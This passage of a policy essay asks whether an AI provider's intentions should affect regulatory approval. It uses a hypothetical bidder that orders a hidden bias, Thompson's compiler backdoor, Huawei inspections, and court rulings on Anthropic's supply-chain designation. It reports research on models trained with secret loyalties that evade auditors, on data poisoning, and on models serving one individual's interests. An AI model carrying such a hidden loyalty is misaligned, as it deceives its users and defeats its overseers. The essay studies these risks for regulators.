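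A harmful system could also be taken off the market even if its provider was not at fault. The AI Office can order a provider to make its system comply, and can restrict or withdraw the system, without showing that anyone meant harm. A provider that disobeys faces a further penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company with €20 billion in annual turnover, this would be up to about €2.7 million a day.

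Much of the evidence of negligence will come from a provider's own files. If a company predicted in its risk assessment that people would use its system to undress others in images, and then launched without a filter, the assessment would help the authority prove fault. A badly run company might conclude that it is safer not to write an assessment. Article 99(7) partly corrects this incentive by making a company's precautions, its cooperation and its willingness to report its own infringement relevant to the fine. A company that had never looked for the risk would have little evidence of any of these.

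## Does a bad intention make a well-behaved system unsafe?

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to summarise bids for building contracts, and two companies, Alder and Birch, each offer one. Testers give both systems the same 10,000 bids and find no favouritism in either. Then a former Birch employee gives the regulator genuine emails in which Birch's founder tells his engineers to make the system favour construction firms he owns, and to hide this from customers. Nobody can establish whether the engineers obeyed.

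Even if only behaviour counts, the regulator may need to treat the two systems differently despite their identical records. A clean record cannot rule out a well-hidden function, so she also needs to consider how likely each company was to build one. Suppose she puts the chance at 0.1% for Alder and, because of the emails, at 20% for Birch. If the tests would miss such a function 90% of the time, the clean record lowers Birch's figure only to about 18% and leaves Alder's at about 0.1%. If the tests would catch it 99% of the time, Birch's figure falls to about 0.25%.

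These numbers are invented, but they show that the founder's intention can be evidence about the system, and that this evidence matters less as the tests improve.

### Does the motive matter in itself?

If outside engineers later prove that Birch's staff ignored the founder and that the two systems are the same in every relevant way, it is much less clear why his wishes should count against the product.

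Philosophers have long argued about a similar question. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it on purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Saemi (2009) calls an eloquent opponent of the doctrine, imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend in dropping the bombs, rather than on facts about the factory, the hospital and the war.

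Scanlon largely agrees in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), and explains why intentions still seem so important. He distinguishes whether an act is permissible from its meaning, which is the significance for other people of the agent's willingness to do it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only to get good publicity. The tyrant does the right thing, but nobody should admire him for it. Similarly, Birch's customers may have reason to despise its founder even if the system it sells is good.

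Scanlon also accepts that an intention can indirectly affect whether an act is permissible, by changing what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot who wants civilians dead may go looking for them if they have left the target.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that aiming at a harm is worse than merely foreseeing it, even when the results are the same. His reason was that someone who aims at a harm lets it guide what he does, so if the harm becomes less likely, he changes his conduct to bring it about.

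A regulator can leave that disagreement unresolved, because she is deciding whether to approve a product, not whether to condemn its maker. Even if Nagel is right that the founder did wrong by giving the order, the regulator still needs a reason to think the wrong affects the system. Nagel's description supplies one that Scanlon could accept. Alder would be pleased if an update removed an accidental bias from its system, but Birch's founder would have a reason to restore a bias he wanted. The two systems therefore differ in what they may do with untested bids and after the next update.

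### Trusting the people who wrote the software

Computer security has a classic argument for considering who made a program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984. He asked how far to trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse, a hidden function that its user would not want, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important.

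Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into instructions a computer can run. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and every later version would still contain them. According to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), no amount of checking source code will protect people from using untrusted code.

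In *Trojan horses*, LeFebvre (1985) quotes Thompson's remark that a Trojan horse would be called a bug if it were not deliberate. Either one leaves a user's account open, but an attacker has to happen upon a bug, while the person who planted a Trojan horse already knows the password and can choose when to use it.

Thompson's conclusion was a little too pessimistic. In a 2009 dissertation, David Wheeler showed how to check a suspect compiler by building its source code with an unrelated compiler, using the result to build the same source code again, and comparing the second build with the suspect. If the two match exactly, the suspect contains nothing that its source code doesn't account for, unless both compilers carry the same trick. Instead of trusting one author, a user only has to assume that two unrelated authors did not conspire.

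Nobody can yet do the same for a large language model. Training a model twice on the same data rarely produces identical weights, and nobody can read the weights well enough to compare them with what the developers say they built.

In *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, Coffee (2004) drew a different lesson from the lecture, that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. The ministry could remove bidders' names before Birch's system sees the documents, and have an unrelated system summarise the same bids. This would make it harder for the founder to favour his own firms, whatever he intended.

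### What inspectors could say about Huawei

Britain tried to manage its doubts about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, by examining its products. A centre in Banbury, owned indirectly by Huawei, tested the equipment used in British networks, and a government-led board oversaw the centre's work. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, the board accepted that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, it offered "only limited assurance" that they had been.

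One reason, close to Thompson's worry, was that the centre could not confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's software build process did not reliably produce the same result twice.

The board criticised Huawei's engineering and did not base its verdict on a finding of bad intent. It did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Huawei promised to reform its engineering. A year later, Converge Digest reports, the board had seen nothing to make it confident that the reforms would succeed and wanted "sustained evidence" of better work.

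The Huawei case is therefore weaker support for judging by intent than people sometimes suppose. Inspectors found faults that would have mattered as much in Swedish or American equipment. But inspection left so much unresolved that officials had to rely on their view of the supplier and its government. In January 2020 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that Chinese law could require Huawei to act against British interests. That July the government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions on chips would make its future products harder to assess.

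### Models with a hidden loyalty

AI researchers have begun to study systems like the one Birch's founder wanted. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, examines the kind of secret loyalty that Chan worries about. The hidden beneficiary could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. The paper reports that people can already train openly available models to show such loyalties on a small scale, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them.

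That supports treating Birch's clean record with suspicion, but a catastrophe would require much more than a demonstration does. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty can be both trainable and capable of catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at the same time. The first is that whoever wants the loyalty can train the AI to have it, and a founder who orders a hidden function may fail to get one.

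A model can also show a skewed loyalty that nobody intended. The conference paper mentions a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This description fits Grok 4. In July 2025, users found it looking up Elon Musk's posts, and xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight models from different laboratories and found that they tended to serve the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even when this harmed the company. The study attributes this to the reporting relationship rather than to the developers' intentions.

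A regulator who looked only for providers with bad intentions would miss some biased systems. She could also blame a provider for something an outsider did. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes the risk that a malicious outsider could tamper with a model's training data to create a secret loyalty. The provider's good intentions would then be real but would not protect its customers.

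### Suspicion that a provider cannot answer

Emails from Birch's founder are evidence about what he wanted from one product. Suspicion is often based on much weaker evidence, such as a company's nationality or politics, and the company may have no way to answer it. Huawei, for example, could not repeal a Chinese law, however much it improved its engineering. The law was a legitimate concern for a telecoms regulator, but if it were enough for exclusion, every Chinese company would fail for every use, and the regulator would have no reason to test their products.

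A dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows how politics can enter such judgements. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these legal powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

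The court case over the first designation closely resembled the example of Alder and Birch. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only difference left was "trust". The government said it could not trust Anthropic because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views. Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

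She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a hearing first. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the government had misunderstood how the technology works, and the company could have "readily dispelled" the mistake if asked.

A month later a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but held that the definition of risk depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic, which builds restrictions into Claude, would add others that blocked military work. The dissenting judge did not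 think the law covered "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

An army needs to know whether its software will refuse an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reason to buy from another vendor, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do. Forbidding every defence contractor to deal with a company requires much stronger evidence.

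The body that judges a provider's loyalties may also have its own interests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that the executive branch, which evaluates models for government use, has the means and motive to give them secret loyalties. The paper recommends an evaluator outside the executive branch.

### The test in the "woke AI" order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a July order on federal AI purchases, also makes a developer's intention part of the test. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

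Suppose a model usually argues for a higher minimum wage when asked about it. It may have learned this from websites in its training data or from paid raters who preferred such answers, or a manager may have ordered it. The transcripts could be identical in all three cases, but only the manager's order is clearly intentional. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a company that noticed its raters' bias and did nothing.

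The order's leading example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, because of how its developer trained it, is not straightforward either. The model was evidently Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google said it tuned the model to show a range of people and failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google meant to encode a preference for variety, but presumably did not mean to produce inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers. Whether it broke a rule like this one depends on which description of its intent an official chooses.

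*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's guidance to agencies, gives no test for "intentionally". Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a model card, and may ask for the results of bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests for a speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it. If the model writes one speech with enthusiasm and hedges the other, the result shows a slant but not whether anyone intended it.

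The guidance also lets agencies ask whether any training took place abroad, and in which country. The answer could help identify who had an opportunity to influence the model, but it could also tempt officials to infer a motive from the country alone.

A vague test leaves a lot to the officials applying it, and a vendor that fails to correct a breach can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. Yet Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance does not require independent evaluation, and that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups, including her own organisation, complained that it was neither objective nor neutral. She is therefore not a neutral observer, but an intention test makes it hard for anyone to show that officials are treating two vendors unequally.

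The most workable part of the order is the option to comply through disclosure. An official can check whether a vendor has disclosed a slant and whether the outputs match the disclosure, without having to decide what anyone was thinking. Disclosure also matters because secrecy makes Birch's plan so dangerous. A ministry that knew about the favouritism would never buy the system.

### Should bad intent count for more than good?

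Under one proposed rule, evidence of bad intent can justify refusing a system or inspecting it more closely, but professed good intent can never justify approving one. This makes sense because nearly every provider professes good intentions, which makes the claim weak evidence, while very few innocent companies have emails ordering a hidden function.

Tests are also less trustworthy when someone is known to want them to miss something. A company that wants to keep a hidden function can study the tests and design around them, as Volkswagen did with its diesels, whereas an accidental fault is not designed to avoid detection. The same 10,000 clean results are therefore weaker evidence of safety for Birch than for Alder.

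How widely the rule applies depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a corrupt system would cost the ministry €50 million in inflated contracts, and refusing a sound one would cost €2 million because the alternative is more expensive. Refusing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of corruption is above about 4%, and for Birch's system it is 18%. If a library wanted a similar product to recommend books, and a corrupt system would cost it €50,000 while refusing a sound one would cost €20,000, the threshold would be about 29%. The library could reasonably keep Birch's system and watch it closely.

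But much of the apparent asymmetry comes from the quality of the evidence, because the rule compares *evidence* of bad intent with a mere *profession* of good intent. Dated training records showing that Alder's engineers rewarded even-handed summaries are evidence of good intent. Alongside good test results, they should make a regulator somewhat more willing to approve Alder's system. A boast by Birch's founder at a party would be a profession of bad intent, and only weak evidence.

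A provider's good intentions make a system safe only if the engineering is competent, so they aren't enough for approval. Bad intentions also need competent engineering to make a system dangerous, so they don't prove that it is. They can still justify refusal when the stakes are high, because a regulator may reasonably refuse a system that has an 18% chance of being dangerous but could not approve one that has only an 18% chance of being safe.

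The rule could also punish the wrong companies. Safety researchers deliberately build models with hidden loyalties to see whether auditors can find them, and their emails might look much like those of Birch's founder. Engineers who discuss how someone could abuse their product leave similar records. If such documents were enough for a refusal, staff would have a reason to stop writing them, just as they may stop writing risk assessments that can lead to a fine. A regulator should therefore look for signs that someone meant to hide the function from the people who would use or assess the product.

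Birch should also have a way to clear itself. The regulator should show it the emails, explain what she suspects and say what would settle the matter. She might accept an examination of the training data by outside engineers, or a new model that an independent team had trained on data it had checked. The refusal should lapse after a fixed period unless she can give new reasons. If the founder sold the company and the new owners replaced the model, his emails would be very weak evidence about the new model.
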